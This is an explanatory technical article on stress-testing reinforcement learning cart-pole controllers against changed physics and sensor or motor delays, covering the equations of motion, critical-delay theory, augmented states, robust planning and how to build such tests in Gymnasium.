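# Stress-testing reinforcement learning controllers with changed dynamics and sensor delay

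## The cart-pole task and what a stress test changes

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. A stress test changes that environment, for example by lengthening a part, weakening a motor or delaying a sensor, to find how large a change makes the controller fail.

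A controller trained in simulation to balance a pole on a moving cart might score 500 out of 500 in episode after episode. A stress test could leave the controller, cart and pole unchanged but delay every sensor reading by a tenth of a second. When the pole leans right, the controller pushes the cart right to bring it back under the pole, and the pole comes upright. But the readings still show a lean to the right, so the controller keeps pushing and drives the pole over to the left. The next correction is also late and starts from a larger lean, so the swings grow until the pole falls.

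This is an illustration, not a recorded run, but measured results also show that a controller with a perfect score can be easy to disrupt. In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) took cart-pole controllers from three standard learning algorithms and trained a second program to force wrong actions on them at the worst moments. On average, between seven and nine forced actions per episode reduced the score by about 490 of the 500 points. An adversary that chooses when to interfere is a harsher test than a slow sensor, but a controller that can balance for 500 steps may still fall after a handful of bad pushes.

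### Policies, returns and the Markov decision process

The learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action is the *policy*, usually written π. The agent is the program that learns the rule and applies it. As Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* guide lays out, everything happens in a loop: the agent performs an action, the environment moves forward one step, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward. One run of the loop from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. During training most algorithms maximise a discounted version,

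E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) defines it with five items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so a policy that knows the current state loses nothing by ignoring the past.

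Cart-pole satisfies the Markov condition in its simplest form, because the four state numbers and the push exactly determine the next four numbers. When the sensor is delayed, the agent's observations no longer satisfy the condition. The agent receives an old state, and the current state also depends on the pushes made since that reading. If the delay is known, the old reading and those pushes together (the *augmented state*) determine the current state, but an ordinary cart-pole policy receives only the reading.

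### The task in full

The most common version comes from Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page describes a cart that moves along a frictionless track with a pole attached by a free hinge. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The agent observes the cart's position x and velocity ẋ, and the pole's angle θ from the vertical and angular velocity θ̇. All four start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole initially leans less than 3 degrees.

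| Quantity | Standard value |
|---|---|
| Gravity, g | 9.8 m/s² |
| Cart mass | 1.0 kg |
| Pole mass, m | 0.1 kg |
| Half the pole's length, l | 0.5 m |
| Force, F | 10 N, left or right |
| Time step, τ | 0.02 s |
| Failure | lean beyond 12° or cart beyond 2.4 m from the centre |
| Reward | 1 per step |
| Cap | 500 steps |

The pole is one metre long, but "length" in the simulator's code means half the pole's length, which often causes mistakes. Older work often capped episodes at 200 steps.

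Two balances govern the motion, one of horizontal forces and one of torques about the hinge. Green, in *Equations of Motion for the Cart and Pole Control Task*, derives both from first principles. With M for the combined mass of cart and pole (1.1 kg), and for a pole whose mass is spread evenly along its length, they are

Mẍ + mlθ̈ cos θ − mlθ̇² sin θ = F

(4/3)lθ̈ + ẍ cos θ = g sin θ.

The 4/3 has two parts: 1 for the pole's mass at distance l from the hinge, and 1/3 for the resistance of a uniform rod to turning about its own centre. Solving the pair for the two accelerations gives

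θ̈ = [ g sin θ − cos θ · (F + mlθ̇² sin θ)/M ] / [ l(4/3 − m cos² θ/M) ]

ẍ = [ F + ml(θ̇² sin θ − θ̈ cos θ) ] / M.

At each step, the simulator computes both accelerations from the current state, then adds to each of the four numbers 0.02 times its rate of change. Google (2020) kept the same equations when it rewrote the environment for JAX, a numerical computing library.

Near the upright position the first equation shrinks to something one can do by hand. With the standard values,

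θ̈ ≈ 15.8 θ − 1.46 F.

The first term is gravity, which increases any existing lean and sets how fast an uncorrected tilt grows. The second is the push, which contributes 14.6 rad/s² at 10 N. Gravity contributes only about 3.3 rad/s² at the 12-degree limit, so an agent with fresh readings has more than enough force to correct a tilt. The difficulty is timing, because each push changes the pole's angular velocity by 0.29 rad/s, or about 17 degrees per second, and the agent must push left or right at every step. It therefore has to alternate rapidly between left and right pushes even when the pole is well balanced.

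If the pole starts upright and at rest and the cart is pushed in the same direction at every step, the pole's lean passes 12 degrees on the ninth step, after 0.18 s. Behzadan and Hsu's worst episodes, in which the pole started with a slight lean, lasted eight steps. A reading that is 0.1 s old is five steps old, which is more than half the time it takes to topple the pole by pushing in one direction. This is why the delay in the opening example matters, even though it sounds trivial.

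The 500-step cap can also hide failures, because it ends an episode after ten seconds. A cart that creeps towards the end of the track and would leave it at second fifteen earns the same 500 as one that would stay centred for hours. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto counted the pole as balanced only after 10,000 steps without failure, or 3.3 minutes.

Other cart-pole environments can differ considerably from Gymnasium's. The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks on the MuJoCo physics engine, includes a *swing-up* version in which the pole starts out hanging down and the agent has to swing it upright before balancing it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used this version for their delay experiments. The action is one continuous number instead of a choice between two pushes, and there are five observations instead of four because the sine and cosine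 of the angle replace the angle itself. A fall does not end the episode, so poor control lowers the score without shortening the run. The default time step is 0.01 s, half of Gymnasium's, so a ten-step delay lasts 0.1 s in the Control Suite and 0.2 s in Gymnasium. Anyone comparing results has to convert delays to seconds first.

Masses also vary between implementations. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.cart_pole* sets the pole at 2 kg and the cart at 8 kg, with forces up to 50 N. These default values are already a large change from Gymnasium's physics.

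### What the test changes

Write the unchanged system, the *nominal environment*, as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ; ξ), where ξ lists the physical constants in the table above. A *dynamics shift* is a change in how the system responds to the same state and action:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ; ξ′), with ξ′ ≠ ξ.

Doubling l to 1.0 m and cutting F to 5 N are both dynamics shifts. Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this kind of shift with a cart-pole whose pole length has been altered. They distinguish it from changes in the reward and in what the agent observes, and note that any of these changes can happen gradually or all at once.

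An *observation delay* leaves the physics alone and ages the reading. With a delay of n steps the agent receives

oₜ = sₜ₋ₙ,

a reading nτ seconds old. An *action delay* sits on the other side of the policy. The agent chooses aₜ at once, but the force that reaches the cart is

uₜ = aₜ₋ₙ.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues define both delays this way and implement them with a buffer between agent and environment.

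For a fixed policy without memory, a sensor delay and a motor delay are nearly equivalent. With either delay of n steps, the force at time t is π(sₜ₋ₙ), and only the first n steps can differ, depending on what fills the buffer before real data arrive. A sensor delay of two steps and a motor delay of three add up to a loop delay of five. The two delays differ more during training, because they change which state and action each reward is based on. In the set-up of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, an agent with a motor delay receives a reward for the current state and an old action, while an agent with a sensor delay receives one for an old state and the current action.

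*Jitter* is variation in the delay from step to step:

nₜ = n + εₜ,

where εₜ is a random whole number that never makes nₜ negative. The control period can jitter in the same way, with τₜ = τ + εₜ and εₜ now in seconds. Under a jittering delay the agent may receive one reading twice and never receive the next, so a correction that suits the average delay is wrong on most individual steps.

### Two experiments under one name

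The question "How robust is reinforcement learning to a longer pole?" can refer to two different experiments, and the literature does not carefully distinguish between them.

In one experiment, the experimenter trains a policy in the nominal environment, stops all learning, and runs this *frozen policy* in the changed environment. Let J(π, ξ) be the expected return of policy π under constants ξ, and let π_ξ be the policy trained under ξ. The frozen test measures J(π_ξ, ξ′), where ξ′ denotes the changed constants. In the other experiment, the change is present throughout training, and the result, J(π_ξ′, ξ′), estimates the best return any policy can reach under the change. The same distinction applies when the change is a delay.

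The gap between the frozen score and the score after training under the change is the part of the loss that comes from the policy's fit to the old conditions rather than the difficulty of the new ones. A low frozen score alone does not show that the changed task is hard, since another policy might manage it easily. If a policy trained under the change scores well, a controller already in service could still fail when the same change occurs. The comparison also assumes that training under ξ′ went well, since poor training makes the changed task look harder than it is.

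Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents with each delay in place and, unless they noted otherwise, evaluated the same policy that was learning. Their curves show how well two algorithms learn to cope with a delay, but people sometimes cite such curves as if they showed how a finished controller performs when its sensor slows down. Behzadan and Hsu attacked policies whose training was already finished.

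The 1985 experiments of Selfridge and colleagues show that a controller can perform poorly after a change in dynamics even when a single policy could handle both conditions. The researchers biased the force, so that a push of 10 N either way became 12 N one way and 8 N the other, roughly like tilting the track. A system trained for one tilt did not work well on the opposite tilt. After several switches of direction, with retraining each time, the system could balance the pole under both tilts without failure.

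Most of their other results concern a mixed case, in which learning continues after the change. When they made the pole ten times heavier, performance dropped. The system had needed 68 failures on average to master the standard pole, and it needed 20 more to master the heavy one. A system trained from scratch on the heavy pole needed 86. The contrast was sharper with a pole cut to two-thirds of the standard length and mass, which took 119 failures to master from scratch but only 6 after the system had mastered the standard pole. A score from training under a change therefore depends on the learner and its history as well as on the physics, which is a reason to run a *reference controller*, a second controller of a different design, through the same test.

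### Why cart-pole, and what it leaves out

The task is older than modern reinforcement learning. Selfridge and colleagues trace their version to work by Michie and Chambers in the 1960s, and Gymnasium's version follows the one in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983). The task appealed to learning researchers partly because the only feedback in these earlier versions came at failure. A fall usually follows a long run of decisions, and the learner has to work out which of them caused it. Gymnasium's reward of 1 per step gives little more guidance, since every step before the fall earns the same. Control engineers also liked the system. Green quotes a description of it as a favourite lecture demonstration and as a model for rockets just after launch, when they are still too slow for the air to steady them.

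Cart-pole is useful for stress testing mainly because its equations are short and fully known. Unlike with almost any robot, a tester can change a single constant, leave everything else alone, run thousands of episodes with little compute, and compare the results with calculations, including the critical delay beyond which a given type of controller cannot keep the pole up.

The cart-pole simulation leaves out many complications of a real machine. The pole is rigid and falls in one plane. Gymnasium's track has no friction, though the 1985 simulation had a little in both cart and hinge. The motor delivers its full 10 N instantly and never wears out. The agent also receives both velocities exactly, whereas a real controller often has to estimate a velocity from successive position readings, which adds noise and further delay. The problem is also small. The swing-up task has 5 observations and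 1 action, while the simulated humanoid that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also test has 67 observations and 21 actions. Cart-pole is useful for learning why a late reading or a longer pole makes a controller fail, but the size of the change a controller tolerates, in seconds or metres, is specific to this cart and pole.

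## What theory predicts when the pole changes or the sensor lags

The harm a late reading does to a balancing controller depends mainly on how old the reading is and how fast an uncorrected tilt grows. Control engineers have studied this combination for decades, mostly with linear controllers, which compute the force as a weighted sum of the measurements. A trained policy is rarely linear, so these results don't predict its score, but they give a tester a fair idea of which changes should be harmless and which a simple controller could not handle.

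### How fast a tilt grows

Near the upright position, with no force on the cart, the equation of motion reduces to θ̈ = λ²θ, where

λ² = g / [ l(4/3 − m/M) ].

With the standard values, λ² = 9.8 / (0.5 × (4/3 − 0.1/1.1)) ≈ 15.8, so the *growth rate* λ is about 4.0 per second. The tilt has one component that grows as exp(λt) and another that decays. The growing component doubles every ln 2/λ ≈ 0.17 s, or about nine steps. A pole released from rest has to pick up speed, so its tilt takes longer to double the first time, about 0.33 s.

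The linearised cart-pole in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) has the same masses, length and gravity. In that model, a tilt of one radian adds 0.16 rad/s to the angular velocity every 0.01 s, which gives the same value of λ², about 16.

The pole's length matters most. Gravity's torque on the pole grows with l, but the pole's resistance to turning grows with l², so the growth rate λ falls as 1/√l. A pole of twice the standard length has a growth rate of 2.8 per second and a doubling time of 0.25 s, and a pole of half the length has 5.6 per second and 0.12 s. Shorter poles are therefore harder to balance, though people tend to expect the opposite because tall objects look unstable. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, suggest checking this at home with an extendable pointer.

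The pole's mass has little effect unless it is large compared with the cart's. A falling pole pushes the cart the opposite way, which speeds up the fall. Doubling the pole's mass raises λ by 3 per cent, and increasing it tenfold raises λ by 22 per cent, to 4.8. Leong and Doyle calculate that a 20 kg gym bar should be about as easy to balance as a light stick, apart from the strain of holding it up.

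Two poles with the same growth rate λ can differ in how hard they are to learn. In the 1985 experiments of Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, one pole was ten times as heavy as the original, and another had two-thirds of the original's length and mass. If the experiments used today's standard masses, λ was about 4.8 for both. Yet their system, learning from scratch, failed more times before mastering the short pole than before mastering the heavy one.

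A weaker motor does not change λ, which does not depend on the force. The pole falls as fast as before, but the controller has less force to catch it. In the linear model, a full push balances gravity at a lean of F/(gM), which is 0.93 radians (53 degrees) at 10 N and 27 degrees at 5 N. The episode ends at 12 degrees, far below both angles, so a half-strength motor still has more than enough force as long as the sensor readings are not delayed.

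### The critical delay for proportional-derivative feedback

A *proportional-derivative* (PD) controller pushes in proportion to the lean and to the lean's rate of change. With readings that are τ seconds old, its force is

F(t) = k_p θ(t−τ) + k_d θ̇(t−τ).

Each newton of force changes the pole's angular acceleration by 1.46 rad/s², so with p = 1.46 k_p and d = 1.46 k_d the pole obeys

θ̈(t) = λ²θ(t) − pθ(t−τ) − dθ̇(t−τ).

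Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, use an equation of this form as a model of human balancing. Substituting θ = exp(st) gives the characteristic equation

s² − λ² + (p + ds) exp(−sτ) = 0.

The pole stays up if every solution s has a negative real part, because then every disturbance dies away.

Suppose an engineer starts from gains that work and changes them gradually. Balance is lost when some solution reaches a real part of zero, which can happen in two ways. At s = 0 the equation gives p = λ². Below that value the push is too weak to overcome gravity, and the pole leans over without swinging back. At s = iω the pole swings at frequency ω without settling, and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

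p = (λ² + ω²) cos ωτ,  d = (λ² + ω²) sin(ωτ)/ω.

The usable gains lie between the line p = λ² and this curve. For small ω the curve is approximately p ≈ λ² + ω²(1 − λ²τ²/2), so it leaves room above the line only if λ²τ² < 2. When the bracket is zero or negative, the curve never rises above the line at any frequency that matters. The *critical delay* is therefore

τ_crit = √2/λ,

about 0.36 s, or 18 steps, for the standard task.

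In the stick-balancing literature, Kovacs and colleagues write the same limit as T/(π√2), where T is the period of the stick's swing when it hangs down. For a one-metre stick, the limit is 0.37 s. This is slightly longer than 0.36 s because their model prescribes the motion of the stick's lower end, so the falling stick cannot push it aside as a pole pushes a cart.

The formula also gives the shortest stick a PD controller can balance, (3/4)gτ². To test this, Kovacs and colleagues had 27 novices balance simulated sticks on a screen while the computer added delay in steps of 0.05 s. The shortest stick they could balance grew with the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts, but was longer than the theoretical minimum. The researchers attribute the excess to errors in perceiving the stick and applying force.

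Such errors matter because the range of usable gains is already much narrower before the delay reaches its critical value. In one worked case, Kovacs and colleagues find that the shortest stick a controller can balance is 0.71 m with perfect gains, 1.67 m if the proportional gain may be wrong by 10 per cent, and 6.43 m if it may be wrong by 50 per cent. Since this length scales with the square of the delay, allowing for the same errors cuts the standard pole's critical delay from 0.36 s to about 0.23 s at 10 per cent and 0.12 s at 50 per cent.

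People balance within these limits. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of 0.08 to 0.22 s for the nervous system's delay when someone balances a stick on a fingertip.

The derivation ignores the cart's position, which a cart-pole policy cannot do for long. In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023) added the cart to the feedback, using a method they credit to Stepan. They found that the range of workable gains shrank as the controller put more effort into positioning the cart. The six participants with many days of practice put less effort into this than the 25 beginners.

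The cart's motion also explains why a controller can fail with a longer pole, even though the pole falls more slowly. The cart has to travel further to get underneath it, and the track still ends at 2.4 m. A policy trained on quick corrections may also do badly when slower ones are needed. In the angle-only model, a longer pole never causes failure, and delay is a greater danger with a shorter pole. Doubling the length halves the effect of both gravity and the push on the pole's angular acceleration, so the smallest workable k_p stays at gM, or 10.8 N per radian. The range of usable gains widens, and any gains that balance a one-metre pole under a given delay also balance a two-metre one.

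### What a two-action controller can afford

Gymnasium's agent cannot push gently, so a stale reading can make it push the wrong way at full strength. A rough sense of the time available comes from a pole that starts upright and at rest while the controller pushes continuously in one direction. The linear model gives

θ(t) = 0.93 (cosh λt − 1),

which reaches 12 degrees after 0.17 s, or about eight steps, close to the simulator's nine. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate and not a stability limit, since a real controller would not start from perfect rest or be wrong for the whole period. Both this figure and the 18 steps for PD feedback are arithmetic on the standard parameters; no cited experiment measured them.

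The controller has to change direction well before the eighth step. After 0.1 s of wrong pushes, the pole leans only 4 degrees but is turning at 86 degrees per second. Even if the controller reverses immediately and keeps pushing the other way, the pole still swings out to about 9 degrees. If it reverses later than about 0.11 s, between the fifth and sixth steps, no sequence of pushes can stop the pole before 12 degrees.

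A delay limit can be calculated for a controller that chooses its push direction from the sign of θ + θ̇/λ, the growing part of the motion, measured τ seconds earlier. After this quantity passes zero, the controller keeps pushing the wrong way for another τ seconds and drives it to 0.93(exp(λτ) − 1). The opposite push can bring it back only from below 0.93, so exp(λτ) must be less than 2. The delay must therefore be shorter than the doubling time of 0.17 s, which is half the critical delay for PD feedback. Even with a delay below this limit, the pole never settles. It swings from side to side, and the swings already reach 12 degrees at a delay of about 0.12 s.

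The critical delay therefore depends on the type of controller as well as the pole. For a specific controller, engineers use the *delay margin*, the extra delay it tolerates before the system becomes unstable, and the *gain margin*, the factor by which the system's response can become stronger or weaker before the system becomes unstable. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes an experiment that estimates a delay margin from data, without a model of the system.

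### A limit for every linear controller

A controller that remembers its recent pushes can do better than PD feedback on old readings. It can use the old reading and the pushes made since then to predict the current state, and act on that prediction. This is called *predictor feedback*. Nagy and colleagues show that with a perfect model and perfect execution, it cancels the delay completely, so the linear theory no longer gives a critical delay. Prediction still depends on an accurate model, and the longer the delay, the less model error any linear controller can tolerate.

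The argument uses the *complementary sensitivity* T. Let L(s) be the response of the whole feedback loop, from the force through the pole, the sensor, the delay and the controller, back to the next force. Then

T(s) = L(s) / (1 + L(s)).

T describes how strongly the closed loop passes sensor noise on to the pole at each frequency. It also determines how much model error the loop can tolerate. If the real system's response to force can differ from the model's by a fraction of up to δ at every frequency, with any phase, the loop is stable for all such errors only if δ times the peak of T is below 1. A motor that is 30 per cent too weak gives an error of 0.3 at all frequencies, while the error from a slow motor grows with frequency.

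Leong and Doyle prove that the peak of T cannot be smaller than exp(λτ). At s = λ the uncontrolled pole's response is infinite, so L is infinite and T(λ) = 1. The delay contributes a factor exp(−sτ) to T. Dividing it out leaves a function whose size at every real frequency is the same as before, because a delay shifts a sine wave without changing its height. At s = λ, however, the value of this function is exp(λτ). If the loop is stable, a theorem of complex analysis (the maximum modulus principle) says that the function's peak over real frequencies must be at least as large as its value at λ. Hence

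peak of T ≥ exp(λτ),  tolerable error δ ≤ exp(−λτ).

A disturbance grows by a factor of exp(λτ) before any correction based on it can reach the pole. For the standard task, this factor is 1.49 at a delay of 0.1 s and 2.21 at 0.2 s. The tolerable error is at most 67 per cent at 0.1 s and 45 per cent at 0.2 s. With no delay the limit is 100 per cent, which no controller could exceed, because an error of that size includes the case of a motor that produces no force.

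| Pole | λ (per s) | Doubling time | Critical delay, PD | Largest tolerable error at 0.1 s | Largest tolerable error at 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half length (0.5 m) | 5.6 | 0.12 s | 0.25 s | 57% | 33% |
| Standard (1 m) | 4.0 | 0.17 s | 0.36 s | 67% | 45% |
| Double length (2 m) | 2.8 | 0.25 s | 0.50 s | 76% | 57% |
| Standard length, ten times heavier | 4.8 | 0.14 s | 0.29 s | 62% | 38% |

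These percentages are upper limits on the error that even the best linear controller could be guaranteed to tolerate, whatever form the error takes. A controller might still keep the pole balanced despite a particular larger error, such as a uniformly weak motor. The guaranteed tolerance of a simple controller is usually much smaller. If PD feedback on the standard pole has its overall gain set in the middle of the stable range, the stability curves allow that gain to be off by about 60 per cent in either direction at a delay of 0.1 s, and by about 17 per cent at 0.2 s.

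Sensor delay and changed dynamics should be tested together because a controller that passes a separate test of each can still fail when both occur at once. For a motor that may lose half its force, many choices of PD gains balance the pole at both full and half strength when the delay is 0.1 s. Above about 0.15 s, no single choice works at both strengths. Even so, some gains can handle a 0.2 s delay with the motor at full strength, and others can handle a half-strength motor with no delay.

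Leong and Doyle also show that a controller cannot avoid the bound by reducing T at some frequencies, because that forces T up at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. In Leong and Doyle's model of human balancing, T peaks between 1 and 2 Hz, the same range in which people's sticks sway, and the swaying grows as the task becomes harder.

The proof covers linear controllers, so it may not apply to a neural network policy that chooses between two pushes, which is far from linear. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, note that similar bounds exist for nonlinear controllers of linear systems, and a cart-pole is nearly linear at small angles. Instead of adding delay, they used a camera to observe a simulated cart-pole and hid more and more of the pole from the top down, which in theory must worsen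 the peak of T for any controller. They compared reinforcement learning with a classical design based on a model fitted to data. As less of the pole was visible, both methods needed more training data and ended up performing worse, and noisier images made the effect stronger. The results match the theory only in trend, so they support using these limits to predict which tests will be harder, but not how many milliseconds of delay a trained policy can tolerate.

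### Why a high return does not guarantee a margin

The limits describe the best that a controller could do, but ordinary training does not push a policy towards them. Doyle made this point about classical control in 1978 with a small counterexample, which *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) reworks for learned policies.

In a standard design problem, the controller minimises the long-run average of squared errors plus squared effort. If the controller receives the full state, the optimal solution has provably good stability margins. If it has to estimate the state from noisy, partial measurements, the optimal solution combines the same kind of feedback with an optimal estimator, and Doyle's example shows that the good margins can be lost. For that example, Venkataraman and Seiler calculate that the optimal controller becomes unstable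 if the system's response to force is more than 1.98 per cent weaker or more than 0.07 per cent stronger than modelled.

They then searched for a policy by trial, without using the known solution. The search started from 30,000 random settings of the policy's four adjustable numbers and improved each by following the gradient of the expected reward. The best policy had a control cost 8.3 per cent above the theoretical optimum. Its margins ran from 0.9633 to 1.0109, so it was slightly less fragile than the optimum but still useless on any real machine. The fragility came from the objective rather than from too little data, because the search used exact values for the reward and its gradient where a real learner would have noisy estimates.

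Doyle's system is not especially hard to control, since its growth rate is about 1 per second, a quarter of the cart-pole's, and its control loop has a delay of one 0.1 s step. The exp(λτ) bound alone would allow errors of up to about 90 per cent, but the optimal controller tolerates less than 0.1 per cent in one direction because the objective does not reward greater tolerance.

The example is deliberately extreme. Gymnasium's cart-pole gives the agent its full state, the case that has good margins in classical theory. A delayed sensor removes that advantage because the agent must then act on incomplete information about the present.

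### What an old reading does to the decision problem

Suppose the sensor is five steps late and the reading shows the pole upright and at rest. If the agent has pushed right five times since the reading was taken, the pole now leans about 3 degrees to the left and is falling at about 85 degrees per second. If the agent has pushed left five times, the pole is falling just as fast to the right. The two cases require opposite pushes, but a policy that receives only the reading must respond to both in the same way.

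The agent's next observation is

oₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ₋ₙ, aₜ₋ₙ; ξ).

When the sensor lags by n steps, the next observation depends on the push made n steps ago, not the one the agent is choosing now, so the Markov property fails. Algorithms that assume this property may credit a push with a change that an earlier push caused.

The remedy is to give the policy the augmented state,

xₜ = (sₜ₋ₙ, aₜ₋ₙ, aₜ₋ₙ₊₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

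the last observed state together with every action issued since. After each step the agent drops the oldest action, adds the newest, and replaces the old reading with the next one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, use this definition and show how it leads to a probability distribution over the unseen current state. In cart-pole there is nothing random between the reading and the present, so the distribution shrinks to a single state, which anyone with the right physics can calculate by running the simulator forward n steps.

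*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys methods for delayed systems and defines the augmented state as the current state sₜ followed by older states and actions. However, the agent has not yet received sₜ. Building the input this way would invalidate a test, because the policy would have a fresh reading and the delay would have no effect. The correct list starts at sₜ₋ₙ, which makes earlier states redundant.

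A problem with delayed actions or observations can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process that differs only in having more states, so standard algorithms apply. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) traces this result to Bertsekas in 1987 for action delays and to Altman and Nain in 1992 for observation delays. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) extended it from constant to random delays.

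Adding past actions to the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the delay. A two-action task with a delay of n steps has 2ⁿ possible action histories for every reading, which is 32 at five steps and 262,144 at eighteen. A neural network only needs n extra inputs, but it still has to learn what each sequence of actions implies. Liotet also proves that a longer delay lowers the best return any policy can reach, even if it makes perfect use of the augmented state. When the environment is random, a policy can't determine the current state exactly from the old reading and the actions taken since.

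A policy that uses the augmented state well does the same job as predictor feedback and has the same weakness, because it has learned what a push does in the nominal environment. If the motor loses half its force, five pushes to the right tilt the pole by about 1.7 degrees instead of 3.4, and a frozen policy will still correct for the larger tilt. Training with the delay protects against the delay, but it may leave the policy more vulnerable to a change in dynamics than one that acts on fresh readings and has nothing to predict.

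### When observation delay and action delay differ

With a constant action delay of n steps, the agent sees the current state but has already chosen the next n pushes that will take effect. The augmented state is (sₜ, aₜ₋ₙ, …, aₜ₋₁), which has the same number of entries as for an observation delay of n steps. Liotet points out that the two delays are therefore still equivalent for a policy that uses the augmented state. The time the policy takes to compute an action adds to the delay, so Lee and colleagues work with a single total.

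The timing of rewards still distinguishes the two during training. Liotet notes, following Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, that an agent with old observations and prompt rewards gets some information about the present, because the reward depends on a state it has not yet seen. In Gymnasium's cart-pole this information is nearly worthless, because a reward of 1 means only that the pole has not fallen. It could be useful in a swing-up task, where the reward rises with the pole's height. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht also show that rewards can be collected at a later step without harming the definition of the problem, as long as they are discounted properly.

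The equivalence also fails when the delay varies. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the state from step 1 arrives at step 3, the state from step 3 at step 4, and the state from step 2 only at step 5. An agent that always acts on the latest arrival would use an older state at step 5 than it did at step 4. Software can reorder readings that carry timestamps, but it can't do the same for motor commands. When two pushes arrive together, or a later one overtakes an earlier one, the cart has already moved before anyone could sort them out. Without timestamps, even the readings are ambiguous, because the agent can't match actions to states. Liotet knew of no reinforcement learning work on that case for observations or actions.

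One way to handle a random delay is to make it constant, as Lee and colleagues' agent does by holding every reading until it reaches the maximum possible age. They tested the method on simulated robots with delays drawn uniformly from 1 step up to a maximum of 5, 10 or 20. It performed almost exactly like an agent with a constant delay of the maximum length, and better than the competing methods for random delays. But with delays of 1 to 20 steps, the average reading is 10.5 steps old on arrival, and the agent doesn't use it until it is 20 steps old. On a cart-pole, where every step of age reduces the tolerable model error, waiting could do more harm than good if long delays are rare.

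### Planning for the worst case

The trade that the waiting agent makes, giving up performance in good conditions to be safe in bad ones, has a general form in the *robust Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has one set of dynamics. The robust version has a set of them, Ξ, which might contain every pole from 0.5 to 2 metres and every motor from 5 to 10 N. The policy's score is its return under the least favourable member, and the aim is to make that as high as possible:

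max over π of [ min over ξ in Ξ of J(π, ξ) ].

The usual training objective is J(π, ξ) for the nominal ξ alone, which is the special case where Ξ has one member. *Domain randomization* trains the policy on many randomly drawn versions of the environment, so its objective replaces the minimum with an average.

The minimum is hard to compute over whole episodes, so the standard method works step by step. It values each state by choosing the action whose worst possible consequence is best:

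V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over ξ of E[ V(s′) ] }.

This makes the calculation tractable, but the minimum now applies separately at every state, as if an opponent could lengthen the pole at one step and shorten it at the next. A real pole keeps the same length throughout an episode. Policies computed this way therefore guard against sequences of events that cannot happen, which is one reason critics call robust policies over-cautious.

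The complaint also applies when ξ stays fixed. Only the worst member of Ξ counts, so a policy gains nothing by performing well on the others, however likely they are. If Ξ contains a condition that no policy can survive, the objective no longer distinguishes between policies. This happens easily. In the PD calculation, with a delay of 0.2 s and a motor anywhere between half and full strength, every choice of gains fails somewhere in the set. If the range is narrowed to within 15 per cent of a known strength, some gains succeed everywhere and others do not. The result depends more on where the boundary of Ξ is set than on the algorithm.

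Still, a policy that balances 95 poles out of 100 and immediately drops the other five has an excellent average, which doesn't show that all five falls were with the shortest poles. The operator may care more about those five. Training can also trade some average performance for robustness. Venkataraman and Seiler added random disturbances to the force during training and found that this restored some of the missing margin in Doyle's example. The size of the disturbance determined how much performance was given up.

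## How to build the test

A test of a frozen cart-pole policy needs a function that changes the physics, a buffer that delays the sensor readings, and a list of test conditions written before the first run. The code is short, but mistakes are easy to miss because a wrongly built test still runs and prints a score.

To freeze a policy, the tester should fix both the network's weights and any statistics used to rescale its observations. Many training set-ups rescale observations by a running mean and spread, and if these keep updating during the test, the policy's inputs slowly adapt to the change. The tester should hold them at their final training values, switch off exploration noise, and choose the policy before seeing any stress results. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) test robust learning methods under a common set of disturbances, and for nearly every method they freeze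 the final policy from training.

### Changing the physics

Gymnasium's cart-pole environment does not accept physical constants as arguments, so the tester has to change them after creating the environment. The new values have to be set on the base environment, `env.unwrapped`. `gymnasium.make` returns the simulator inside several layers of wrapper code, and setting a new pole length on the outermost layer does not affect the simulator.

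Even there, changing one constant at a time gives wrong physics. jeremybk21 (2023) published a copy of Gymnasium's code with a continuous action, in which the constructor computes the total mass M and the product ml once and stores them. An older copy at the University of Leoben does the same. The function that advances the simulation reads the pole's mass and half-length afresh at every step but uses the stored values of M and ml. How much this matters depends on which constant the tester changes:

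| Constant changed alone | Result |
|---|---|
| Half-length, 0.5 to 1.0 m | The pole's motion near upright is correct; a full push accelerates the cart about 3% too little |
| Pole mass, 0.1 to 1.0 kg | The growth rate λ is 6.8 per second instead of 4.8, and each push turns the pole 3.6 times too strongly |
| Cart mass, any value | Nothing changes |
| Force or gravity | Correct |

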